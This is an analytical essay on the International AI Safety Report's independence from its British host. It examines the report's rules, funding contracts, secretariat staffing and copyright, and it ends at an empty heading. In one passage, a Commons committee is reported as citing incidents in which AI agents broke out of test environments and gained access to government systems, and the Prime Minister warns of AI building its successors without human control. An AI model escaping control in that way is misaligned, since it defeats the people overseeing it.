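# The independence of the International AI Safety Report from the British government

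## The report, its British host and the change in British policy

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they bring and what methods exist to reduce those risks. It does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the report. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts.

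As the report's host, Britain has a much larger role than the other governments. It commissioned the report, pays for much of it and supplies staff for the secretariat, the office that organises the work, collects comments and coordinates edits. Since the first full edition came out, British AI policy has turned toward economic growth and national security, which raises the question of whether the report has stayed scientifically independent of its host.

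### The editions

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak's government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the government's publication page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable systems of the day. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the responsible ministry. Part of the secretariat works in the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up around the time of the summit to test advanced models. The rest works at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. Mila contracts and pays the writers under an agreement with DSIT.

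Five publications have followed.

| Edition | Date | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | A first synthesis for the AI Seoul Summit, under the title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* |
| 2025 report | 29 January 2025 | The first full edition, for the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | A short report on new capabilities and what they imply for risk |
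| Second Key Update | November 2025 | A short report on technical safeguards and risk management |
| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | The second full edition, for the India AI Impact Summit, with a narrower scope |

The project grew between the interim and full editions. In the foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) counted 96 contributing experts and listed the main changes as more rigour throughout, new material on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) and a structure better suited to policymakers. The Key Updates came later because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to keep up.

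Britain took on the secretariat temporarily. In DSIT's press release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the government promised to keep providing it "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and said that talks at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes might produce one. A year later, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, still placed the secretariat in AISI and described its task as "operational support". Britain has remained the host even though the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. That panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio, who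 chairs the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel and has presented the two efforts as complementary.

### How British policy changed

Economic growth was already a goal of British AI policy before the report existed. In March 2023 the Sunak government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach, with no new AI law and existing regulators in charge of their own sectors. The Bletchley summit later added a concern with severe risks from the most capable models, and that concern led to the report.

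The Labour government that took office in July 2024 at first kept both. In the King's Speech that month it promised to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Within days Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State at DSIT, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to draw up a plan for using AI to raise growth. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations, including a large expansion of public computing capacity, special zones for data centres and faster adoption of AI in public services. The government took up all 50. Clifford also recommended continued support for AISI, so the plan maintained safety research but changed the order of priorities. Kyle's comment on the 2025 report, in *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, reflects the new order. He spoke first of kickstarting growth,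 transforming public services and raising living standards, and then added that safety "must be baked in from the outset".

Two decisions in February 2025 had more to do with security. At the Paris summit, for which Bengio's team had written the 2025 report, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 other countries and organisations signed. Britain said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Then, on 14 February, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said AISI would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. These risks were the use of AI to develop chemical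 and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it would run jointly with the Home Office.

The new name can make the change look bigger than it was, since AISI had worked on weapons and cyber risks from the start and Kyle presented the change as a clarification of its purpose. But the government had now said publicly which subjects the institute would not work on, and its staff help run a report that had devoted a section to bias only two weeks earlier.

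Ministers had intended to publish the promised AI bill before the end of 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and later that year it slipped again. The government reached agreements with AI companies more quickly. On the day it renamed AISI, it announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to explore using AI in public services. It signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, and the AI Security Institute advertises a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind on its home page. The report assesses the products of all three companies, and all three appear among the industry reviewers whom Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank in the 2026 report. The host's commercial and research ties to these companies are a reason to check the text for leniency toward them,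 but only that.

By the spring of 2026, security featured prominently in the government's account of AISI's work. Answering a question in the House of Lords, the government whip Lloyd said that AISI worked "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners, sharing information on AI capabilities relevant to their mutual national security (Lloyd 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Lloyd also cited AISI's formal agreements with the American and Singaporean institutes and its role in coordinating the international network of such bodies.

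### What happened to DSIT, and where AISI sits now

Andy Burnham broke up DSIT within days of becoming Prime Minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official fact sheet of 22 July, lists where its responsibilities went. The old business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and AISI itself went to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister. Early reactions, including the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, described the change as a merger of DSIT into the new business department, which is only partly right. Paul Nurse, the society's president, warned there that science must not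 become a junior partner.

Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) specified that responsibility for AISI passes to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines 10 Downing Street with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The unit also houses an AI Taskforce, which is led by Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, and has a remit to transform public services and promote growth. In October, AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT, but the Cabinet Office had announced AISI's new vice-chair in September, which fits the move.

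The British half of the secretariat now belongs to an institute at the centre of government, next to a unit with a mandate to promote growth. The institute was already close to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that Leung had until then been both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. Neither of the Cabinet Office's July announcements mentions the International AI Safety Report, so they do not show who takes over DSIT's agreement with Mila or who would commission a further edition.

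### The turn of November 2026

By July 2026, British policy had moved steadily away from the concerns of Bletchley. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a critical review of the government's approach. The committee accepted the growth agenda but argued that it depends on trust, and that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems had damaged that trust. Britain still had no legislative framework for the most capable models, more than two years after the King's Speech. The committee pointed out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will show it new models before release or disclose incidents. It identified ten gaps, including that there was no power to halt a deployment and no duty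 to report incidents, and called for legislation alongside an international convention.

Burnham went further on 30 November, warning the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the programme. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, cyber defences and protecting public services.

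The warning was based on advice from AISI, which had written to Burnham the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and reports its view that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. AISI will also publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. The institute that houses the report's secretariat therefore also advises ministers and takes part in policy, and in late 2026 its advice was pushing policy back toward the severe risks that the Bletchley summit had focused on.

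Most of this history came too late to affect any edition so far. The 2025 report was finished on 5 December 2024, as Bengio noted in a postscript on newer models. That was more than five weeks before the Action Plan and ten weeks before AISI was renamed. Planning for the 2026 report ran from February to July 2025, so it began in the same month as the Paris refusal and the renaming. Any effect of the change in policy should therefore appear in the differences between these two editions. The 2025 report is an imperfect baseline, since Kyle had commissioned the Action Plan while the report was still being written. Burnham's speech and the break-up of DSIT could only influence a later edition.

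### Five questions about independence

A report can be independent of its sponsor in some respects and not in others. For example, a university that pays for a history of itself can leave every sentence to the historian and still decide that the book stops in 1950. The independence of the International AI Safety Report is therefore easier to assess as five separate questions.

1. **Who appoints the Chair?** Britain chose Bengio in 2023, and in January 2025 the government announced that Bengio would continue for that year. A sponsor who renews an appointment year by year may have influence without ever asking for a change to the text.
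2. **Who sets the scope?** Whoever does this decides which risks get a chapter at all. The Bletchley mandate was broad, and the 2026 edition is narrower than the one before it.
3. **Who decides the wording?** On the 2025 publication page the government declared that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Bengio and colleagues likewise state that the writers had full discretion, and the Chair has the last word.
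4. **Who pays?** Writers who depend on one government's money may anticipate its wishes, and a funder can always stop.
5. **Who publishes?** The publisher controls the date, the press release and the company that the text keeps, such as ministers' forewords. The government first put the 2025 report on its own website and later moved it to a separate one.

The public assurances of independence mostly concern the report's wording. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, for example, Bengio, the Chair, wrote that it was important that the British government "agreed that the scientists writing this report should have complete independence". This is a real commitment, and Bengio vouches for it, but it came from the host and does not by itself settle who chooses the next Chair or pays for the next edition.

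The claim that nobody has found signs of interference is separate from the claim that the arrangements make interference impossible. A reader could accept the first based on the texts and contributors' testimony, and still reject the second after looking at the contracts.

### What drift would look like

Outsiders can compare editions of the report, though they cannot watch the drafting. "Drift" here means a change in topics, emphasis or conclusions that brings a new edition closer to the host's policy. British policy had two new emphases in 2025, growth and security, and drift toward one would look different from drift toward the other.

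If the report drifted toward promoting growth, it would give more space to benefits and productivity and treat risks mainly as obstacles to adoption. Warnings about acting too early would gain weight relative to warnings about acting too late. Topics that are expensive for AI companies, such as copyright, market concentration and energy use, would get less space. The report would also describe the most severe risks more mildly, because confident findings about loss of control (systems that operate outside anyone's control) strengthen the case for the law that ministers kept postponing.

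If the report drifted toward security, it would give more space to severe risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and criminal misuse, and describe them in firmer language. It might also rely more on testing by government institutes. It would cover bias less or not at all, since the government had said AISI would no longer focus on it. The same would probably happen to privacy and other social harms.

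Both predictions allow for less coverage of privacy or copyright, so a reduction there would not show which policy influenced the report, if either did. The treatment of severe risks is more informative. If the 2026 report is blunter than its predecessor about weapons or loss of control, that is evidence against drift toward growth but consistent with drift toward security.

British influence on the report's narrower scope is possible but unproven, because other causes would produce the same text. The evidence on cyberattacks may have grown. The UN panel gave the Chair a reason to leave broader social questions to others. Bengio's own research concerns catastrophic risk, so he could have chosen this focus without British influence. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, is another possible cause. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it emphasised the particular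 safety risks at the frontier of AI, though it also recognised wider effects on fairness and privacy. Narrowing to frontier risks therefore brings the report closer to the host's 2025 policy and also back to its founding mandate of 2023, and the text alone cannot show which of the two its writers had in mind.

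## What the written rules guarantee and what they leave open

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the only rules for the report that the government has published. These 33 short clauses of "principles and procedures" went online on 1 February 2024, before the interim report came out. The government presented the members of the Expert Advisory Panel on the same day. Its press release for both, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, traced the rules to best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN.

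According to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the Chair and the panel agreed these rules. It is hard to know how much the panel contributed, since its membership and the finished text became public at the same time.

### The powers of the Chair and the secretariat

Clause 17 matters most for independence. The Chair takes advice from the panel but has the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, "including wording in the final version". No government, including Britain's, has a vote or a veto. Within the rules, a British minister who wanted a finding removed could only try to persuade Bengio, the Chair. At the IPCC, by comparison, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

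Clauses 26 to 30 give the secretariat the administrative work and let it advise the Chair on who should write the report and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Under clause 29, it also advises the Chair "in all their duties". Those duties include choosing the scope, so the rules allow British officials in the secretariat to advise on which risks the report covers.

There are ordinary reasons for this arrangement, since a report with around a hundred contributors needs an office, and civil servants know what other civil servants will read. But the rules do not divide the tasks between the staff at AISI and the staff at Mila, or require AISI's staff to keep their work for the report separate from their work for ministers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, rates AISI's legitimacy and resilience as "strained" because ministers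 created the institute without legislation and later changed its mandate for political reasons. If a minister pressured a member of the secretariat, that person could appeal to clause 17 and to the general duties of the civil service, but not to any law on AISI's independence.

### A disputed sentence

Suppose a writer drafts the sentence "Voluntary agreements do not ensure that governments can test the most capable models before release." This is a factual claim, and it would be awkward for a government that relies on such agreements.

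A British official in the secretariat may see a draft sentence before anyone outside the project does. Under clause 30, the secretariat can advise the Chair that a blunt sentence will put policymakers off and suggest a milder one. The draft then goes to the panel that advises Bengio, which has to meet at least twice for each report. A second British official reads it there. The government's July 2025 list of panel members gives the British seat to Chris Johnson, the Chief Scientific Adviser in DSIT. His seat carries no special rights. A lawyer from the US Department of Commerce held the American seat, and several other members also worked for their governments.

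The British member could object to the sentence without calling it false, by arguing that it implies a need for legislation and so breaks the ban on policy recommendations in clause 11. The secretariat then collates the objection with the other comments. This involves some judgement, because a summary can make one member's objection look like a general worry, or the reverse. Under clause 31, the Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair alone decides under clause 32.

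Suppose Bengio keeps the sentence. The secretariat coordinates the edits, and the panel receives a near-final version. Under clause 33, members who still disagree, including the British member, may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) did this for the Irish member.

British officials can therefore handle the sentence at six points: the advice on presentation, the panel's first reading, the collation of comments, the search for consensus, the edits and the panel's second reading. The secretariat is responsible for four of these, and the person doing that work might be a Mila employee rather than a British official. Officials do not have the power to decide at any of the six points.

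The procedure protects a sentence best after the panel has seen it, because more than 30 people from other countries and organisations then know the original wording, and some of them would probably notice if it disappeared. The protection is weaker before that. If the Chair accepts a milder version during drafting, the panel never learns that there was a stronger one. Only panel members have the right to publish a dissent in a footnote. A writer who thinks the Chair gave way too easily can only argue, resign or speak to the press.

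The interim report shows one more route for government influence, which the rules do not mention. In the acknowledgements, the secretariat thanked several British organisations for comments and feedback, including AISI, which also housed the secretariat as it coordinated the report.

### What the rules leave out

The rules don't cover how a Chair is appointed, how long the term lasts or the grounds for removal. Ministers had commissioned Bengio before the rules came out. Under clause 13, the secretariat was asked to explore options for reports after 2024 and to announce a plan before the second publication. Bengio's renewal for 2025 was announced on the day of that publication, in a single line in the notes to *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*.

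This is the most serious gap, because nearly every protection in the rules depends on the Chair. Bengio is a famous scientist with a university post and other platforms, so he would lose little in a public dispute with the British government. A less established successor on a one-year term might be more hesitant to refuse a request, even under the same rules.

The rules do not mention money. The Chair may choose any writers, but no clause guarantees a budget to pay them or stops the host from cutting the budget after an edition it disliked.

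The rules are also vague about publication. Clause 12 set the first edition for the second quarter of 2024 and the second for the fourth quarter, but the second came out in late January 2025 because the government had always meant it to coincide with the Paris summit. No clause specifies who may move a date, and publication is not among the Chair's powers in clause 17. The rules don't give the government the power to delay a finished report or the Chair the power to insist on its release. Ministers could therefore hold back an edition, for instance until after a vote in Parliament, without breaking any of the 33 clauses. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

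The rules also leave several smaller matters open. All three editions open with forewords by ministers, but the rules do not mention forewords, so it is unclear whether the Chair's authority over "content" extends to them. The rules also do not provide for a change of host or ministry, and they did not require the Chair's or the panel's consent when the Cabinet Office took over AISI. They include no complaints procedure, so a contributor who believed that the secretariat had overstepped could complain only to the Chair or to the secretariat itself.

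### Openness and declarations of interest

Under clause 3, the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security classification. This exception applies to the process, so it gives no government a right to remove findings from the text, but it could justify withholding the drafts, the panel's comments or the Chair's replies. No other clause requires anyone to publish these. Clause 3 also does not specify who decides what is confidential. AISI has many legitimate secrets because it tests unreleased models and shares information with security agencies. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether withheld material was one of these secrets or embarrassing correspondence about a draft.

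Clause 7 requires reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The three editions meet this requirement only in part. Each names its contributors and their employers, and the interim report also recorded that two senior advisers had since left for new posts, Pascale Fung at Meta and Paul Christiano at the American AI Safety Institute. No edition has a section for declarations of interest. Contributors may have declared interests privately, but a reader of the report would not learn about their grants, shareholdings or consultancy work.

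An employer's name can also leave out relevant information about a contributor. The 2026 report lists Bengio under the Université de Montréal, LawZero and Mila. It does not explain there that he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI systems, and founder of Mila, which pays the writers. Both roles are given in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, the page on the UN's own AI panel. Another contributor, Nicole Wheeler, appears under the University of Birmingham in the 2025 report and under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in the 2026 report. A foreign reader could easily miss that this agency is a British public funder of research.

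*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that such a panel needs independence from both industry and states. The International AI Safety Report has done more to secure its independence from industry. Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report "to avoid conflicts of interest", and admitted them as reviewers only for the next edition. The reference list has asterisks beside works published by AI companies and preprints where at least half the authors work for one. Works by government bodies are not marked, although the host's own institute publishes research in the same field.

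### Rules for the first report only

Clause 15 limits every clause after it to "the first two iterations of the first report", which were the interim report and the 2025 report. Those clauses cover the Chair's powers, the secretariat's duties and the procedure for disputes. Clause 14 called for a review and update of the rules before any further reports.

There is little public evidence that the review took place. The government's web page on the rules and the panel for Bengio's report records one update since 2024, on 4 July 2025, which changed only the list of panel members. The page announces a second report but still has the old rules. Revised rules may exist elsewhere, because the project now publishes on its own website. But Bengio and colleagues do not mention any rules, old or new, when they describe their process at the front of the 2026 report.

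Everyone most likely carried on as before. The 2026 report repeats its predecessors' statement that the Chair bears ultimate responsibility, and the panel still comments on a consolidated draft. People had already departed from the written rules without trouble. Clause 23 provides seats for the Bletchley participants and the UN, yet the OECD had a nominee on the panel for the 2025 report.

A missing update matters more for the scope. Under clause 4, reports should aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks of "the AI systems which are determined to be in scope". On a natural reading, the Chair may choose which systems to cover and should then cover their risks in full. The 2026 report covers general-purpose AI, as the 2025 report did, but leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio can reasonably answer that clause 17 gives the Chair the final decision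 on scope and that clause 4 only states an aim. His answer would be stronger if a revised clause 4 allowed for a report on emerging risks alone, with a date and a list of those who agreed to the revision.

Bengio wrote in the foreword that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation", but did not name those consulted. Under the 2024 rules, British officials could have taken part as advisers to the Chair without anyone having to record their advice.

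### The ban on policy recommendations

The ban on policy recommendations predates the written rules. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the statement that launched the project on 2 November 2023, said that the report would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Clause 11 repeats this and adds that reports will be "neutral on policy issues". Because the ban came before the first draft, the Labour government and the turn toward growth and security, it cannot be an example of drift.

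The ban on policy recommendations also has a good scientific defence. The governments that nominated people to the panel, including China, Saudi Arabia, France and, for the 2025 report, the United States, disagree about regulation. If the writers had proposed, say, licences for the most capable models, every government would have had a reason to fight over the proposal, and panel members who were supposed to comment on evidence would have become negotiators. The evidence sections would have suffered too, since each side would have wanted findings that supported its position. The ban also restrains the British government, whose ministers cannot ask the writers to endorse the AI Opportunities Action Plan or to recommend that other countries copy AISI.

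But the ban on policy recommendations is convenient for ministers. On 29 January 2025, Kyle sent the new report to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He opened his letter with the government's plan to accelerate growth, and noted further down that the report contained no such recommendations. Parliament therefore received more than 200 pages on AI and its risks, with nothing that the minister had to accept or reject.

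In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remained voluntary, while a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Under Clause 11, they could not say whether other countries, including Britain, should do the same. This omission benefits a government that keeps postponing a law more than one that has already passed it.

The writers have sometimes come close to giving advice. Bengio's interim report concluded that the precautionary principle implied an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, which is close to a request for funding. In the 2025 and 2026 reports, the writers promise only to avoid "specific" policy recommendations, a narrower commitment than the one in clause 11. Some readers still find recommendations in the reports. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from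 the International Institute for Sustainable Development, says that the 2026 report "recommends" combining several approaches to risk management.

The ban probably helps the scientists more than it hurts them, because they can still publish findings that are uncomfortable for a government. But it also means that a lack of criticism of British policy in an edition is not evidence that the writers deferred to the host, since the rules would have kept such criticism out under any host.

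### Assurances and disclaimers

The editions' statements about independence either assure readers that the writers were free or protect the contributors and governments from responsibility for the text.

| Edition | Writers' freedom | The government's promise | Whose views the text represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | The writers "collectively had full discretion" | Bengio reports that the government agreed to "complete independence" | It "does not represent" the views of the Chair, individual contributors or governments |
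| 2025 report | Same wording | Same wording | Same wording |
| 2026 report | The writers "jointly had full discretion" | No such sentence in Bengio's foreword | It "does not necessarily represent" their views |

The assurance about discretion has hardly changed, and it agrees with clause 17. It concerns who decided, and writers can have full discretion while receiving a great deal of advice. DSIT went much further on the page for the 2025 report, where it claimed that there was no industry or government influence. Taken literally, that cannot be right, because in the same paragraph DSIT praised the "valuable input" of industry leaders and added that the Chair and writers had included feedback where needed. Government nominees also commented on the drafts. DSIT presumably meant that no company or government could dictate the text, a weaker claim that the rules support.

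The official descriptions of the panel have changed more. When the rules came out, Bengio said in the government's press release that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". On its web page for the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the UK government wrote that the panel "oversaw" the work, and in his foreword Bengio credited the panel with helping to shape the scope. By October 2025, in the First Key Update, Bengio described its role as "technical feedback only", and the 2026 report uses the same words. The later description puts more distance between governments and the text, which might reflect a smaller role for the panel or only more careful drafting about a role that had always been advisory.

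The disclaimer protects governments, including Britain's, by letting them disown a finding. Under its original wording, the text did not represent the Chair's views, which was odd because the Chair had the final say on every sentence. The softer "does not necessarily represent" is more accurate and first appeared in Bengio's Second Key Update in November 2025.

The 2026 foreword omits a sentence, found in both earlier editions, about Britain's promise of complete independence. Bengio may simply have written a new foreword, since the text differs throughout and also omits the thanks to the government that stood next to that sentence. The 2026 report does have a paragraph on independence, which the earlier editions lacked under that name. That paragraph describes the freedom the writers had, but nothing in the report's front matter replaces the Chair's statement that the host had committed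 to independence.

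## What the contracts, staffing and ownership show

The 2024 rules do not mention money, but British ministries must publish notices of their larger contracts. DSIT published notices for three contracts connected with the report, together worth a little under £1 million.

| Work | Supplier | Value | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report and 2025 report | Mila | £200,000 | Concluded 16 August 2024 |
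| 2025/26 edition | Mila | £720,000 | 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026 |
| Translation of the 2025/26 edition | Acolad UK | £62,820 | 18 September 2025 to 27 February 2026 |

### What the money buys

The UK government's notice for the first contract described the work as a final report "and an interim publication". The contract is dated three months after the interim report came out, which is odd. Mila had also recruited writers long before the contract. Its *Call for applications* offered one to two weeks of paid work in March 2024 to people from universities and civil society, and excluded employees of commercial companies. The recruits would draft sections of up to ten pages, revise them after comments from the panel and others, and check them again after the central writers had edited them.

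DSIT and Mila may have had an earlier agreement that is not in the notice. The contract date may also be a clerical shortcut, since DSIT published the notice on the same day. Otherwise, Mila took on paid writers before it had a signed contract, and DSIT could have disputed the bill for a report it had already read.

The second contract is better documented. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), a notice dated 23 April, announced its plan to give Mila the work. DSIT confirmed the award on 19 May and moved the start from mid-May to 3 June. For £720,000, Mila had to find, contract, employ and pay the specialists who write the report and the graphic designers, language reviewers, proofreaders and copyeditor who prepare it for publication.

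The price was 3.6 times that of the first contract. DSIT gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how much of the increase went to writers. Bengio's team also produced the two Key Updates during the contract's term, although the notices mention only the main report.

The sum is modest for the number of people involved. The 2026 report lists 33 writers, including the lead writers and chapter leads. If Mila had spent the whole £720,000 on them, they would have received an average of about £22,000 each. Thirty of the 33 give an affiliation other than Mila, and two describe themselves as independent. The report was probably a part-time job for most of them, and losing it would not have ended their careers. The lead writers probably depended on it more.

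Several costs fall outside the Mila contracts. The largest is probably pay for the AISI staff in the secretariat, for which DSIT has published no figure. If nine people worked on the report full time and each cost the ministry £60,000 a year, the total would be £540,000, or three quarters of the second Mila contract. The real figure could be much lower, because the lists of names do not show how many hours each person worked. DSIT bought the translations separately (DSIT, 2025). The notices also leave out panel members' time, and it is unclear whether the Mila contract covers Mila's own secretariat staff.

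### Why Mila got the work without competition

DSIT awarded both Mila contracts directly, without inviting other bidders. In 2024 it justified this in two sentences, saying that only Mila could supply the service "owing to technical reasons". In April 2025 it again cited technical reasons, added that the work extended an existing service, and gave a much fuller justification.

DSIT's main argument was that it was "essential" for the writers to be accountable to the Chair, Bengio, whom ministers had appointed. Paying them through Mila, which the notice calls "Yoshua's organisation", would link them directly to him. DSIT concluded that no other organisation could provide that link.

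This is some of the best documentary evidence for the report's independence, because the ministry was giving a legal reason for spending £720,000 without competition rather than reassuring the public in a press release. Its reason was that the writers should answer to the Chair. Bengio selects the writers, and their contracts are with Mila, an institute in Montreal, so a minister who disliked a chapter could not dismiss its writer and would have to put pressure on Bengio or Mila.

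DSIT also argued, less convincingly, that Mila had the specialist knowledge to find and recruit suitable experts because it was a leader in AI safety research and had the largest concentration of academic deep learning researchers. Only one of the 33 writers of the 2026 report gives Mila as an affiliation, so the size of Mila's research staff had little to do with who wrote it. Other universities could presumably have hired the same people, though they could not have offered the connection to Bengio.

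That connection has since loosened. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) described Bengio as the institute's founder and scientific director. By February 2026, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report listed him as scientific advisor at Mila. A ministry that wanted to reuse that justification would have to explain why Mila still provides a direct link to the Chair.

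Under this arrangement, the Chair's own institute receives money because of the Chair's appointment. DSIT said in the notice that it had prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, but the notice does not include the result. Most of the money should pass through Mila to the people who do the work, which limits the institute's gain. Still, Mila has a reason to want the contract renewed, and DSIT decides whether to renew it.

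### The Chair as a ministerial appointee

Britain chose Bengio as Chair in 2023. In an April 2025 notice, DSIT called him a "direct Ministerial Appointment", a post that a British minister can fill personally, without an open competition. The Secretary of State had agreed to extend the appointment by 12 months.

The official term was slightly longer, at 14 months. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Murray (2025), a minister of state at DSIT, told Parliament in December 2025 that it ran from 29 January 2025 to 31 March 2026. The same list includes Matt Clifford as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities, a "Sovereign AI Champion", and Ian Hogarth, whose term as chair of AISI had just ended. Administratively, the Chair of an independent scientific review therefore holds the same kind of post as the people who promote the government's AI policy. This means that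 a minister controls Bengio's appointment, though it does not make him a government spokesman.

Murray gave Bengio's time commitment as 26 days a year. Bengio may well work more than this, but nobody could check every change to a long report in 26 days. His authority as Chair over the wording therefore depends a good deal on the lead writers and the secretariat bringing him the right disputes.

It is not clear whether Bengio receives any pay. Murray was asked for each appointee's annual remuneration and introduced the list as if it contained this, but it gives no figure for anyone. When the business department was asked the same question, its minister Dearden (2025), in *Department for Business and Trade*, gave either a sum or the word "Unremunerated" for each person. One co-chair of the Steel Council received £850 a day. At that rate, 26 days would come to £22,100, which would be unlikely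 to sway a professor with Bengio's other posts. DSIT more likely left out the pay information through carelessness than to keep it secret.

In January 2025, the UK government described DSIT's contribution as "operational support". That fairly describes the secretariat's work but understates the role of the ministry, which also appoints the Chair and pays for the writing.

### Who works in the secretariat

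Three of the publications list the secretariat by name, so it is possible to follow the balance between the British institute and Mila.

| Publication | AISI | Mila | AISI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 report | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Second Key Update | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 2026 report | 9 | 5 | 64% |

The British share fell because Mila added three people. The Second Key Update of November 2025 already listed all five Mila members, and the only further change by February was one more name at AISI. One of the new Mila members, Cassidy MacNeil, is senior assistant and head of operations in Bengio's office, according to Mila's staff profile *Cassidy MacNeil*. The Chair thus had at least one close colleague among the people running the process.

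However, British officials were still the majority, and the lists do not show what each person did or how senior they were, both of which matter. For example, five Mila employees who handled the comments and edits would protect the text's independence better than five who arranged travel and contracts.

Only three of the eight British AISI staff named in the 2025 report appear in the 2026 report, while both of the original Mila members stayed. Civil servants change jobs often, so this turnover is not suspicious. But it left Mila with more of the project's institutional memory, and most of the British staff on the 2026 edition had not worked on the 2025 one.

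### Ownership and the separate website

The 2025 and 2026 reports are both marked "Crown owned", meaning that the British state holds the copyright. Under British law, the Crown automatically holds copyright in what its officials write in the course of their duties. Officials did not write the reports, so "Crown owned" probably means that the writers or Mila transferred their rights. The text nevertheless carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views.

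Ownership gives the government limited control over the published reports, because it releases them under the Open Government Licence. Anyone may copy, adapt and republish them, even commercially, if they credit the source. If ministers took the 2026 report offline, Bengio or a university could lawfully republish it. The licence does not cover drafts that the government has not released. The notices do not specify when Mila must transfer the rights, or whether the Chair could publish a finished draft that the ministry had refused to release.

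The 2025 report also looked like a ministry publication in smaller ways. It was number DSIT 2025/001 in the ministry's research series, and enquiries went to a secretariat mailbox at DSIT. It also listed the Scientific Lead at Mila as a contact for questions about the content, but the report published a year later gave only the DSIT mailbox. These details make it harder for a foreign reader to distinguish the report from a British government study, though they do not show any influence over the text.

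The report's website and publicity moved away from the ministry. The government withdrew its own page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and directed readers to a separate site, where future editions would also appear. DSIT (2024) had also hosted the interim report, and in October 2025, a week after the First Key Update, it added a link there to the new site. The government had announced the 2025 report itself, but the Office of the Chair issued the 2026 report's press release from Montreal. The Office's earlier release, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, listed the press offices of both Mila and DSIT as contacts.

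Having a separate website makes the report look less like a government document and protects it from changes to government web pages. The site makes the Chair more independent only if the Chair's team controls the domain and can upload a report without asking the ministry.

### What a displeased ministry could do, and when

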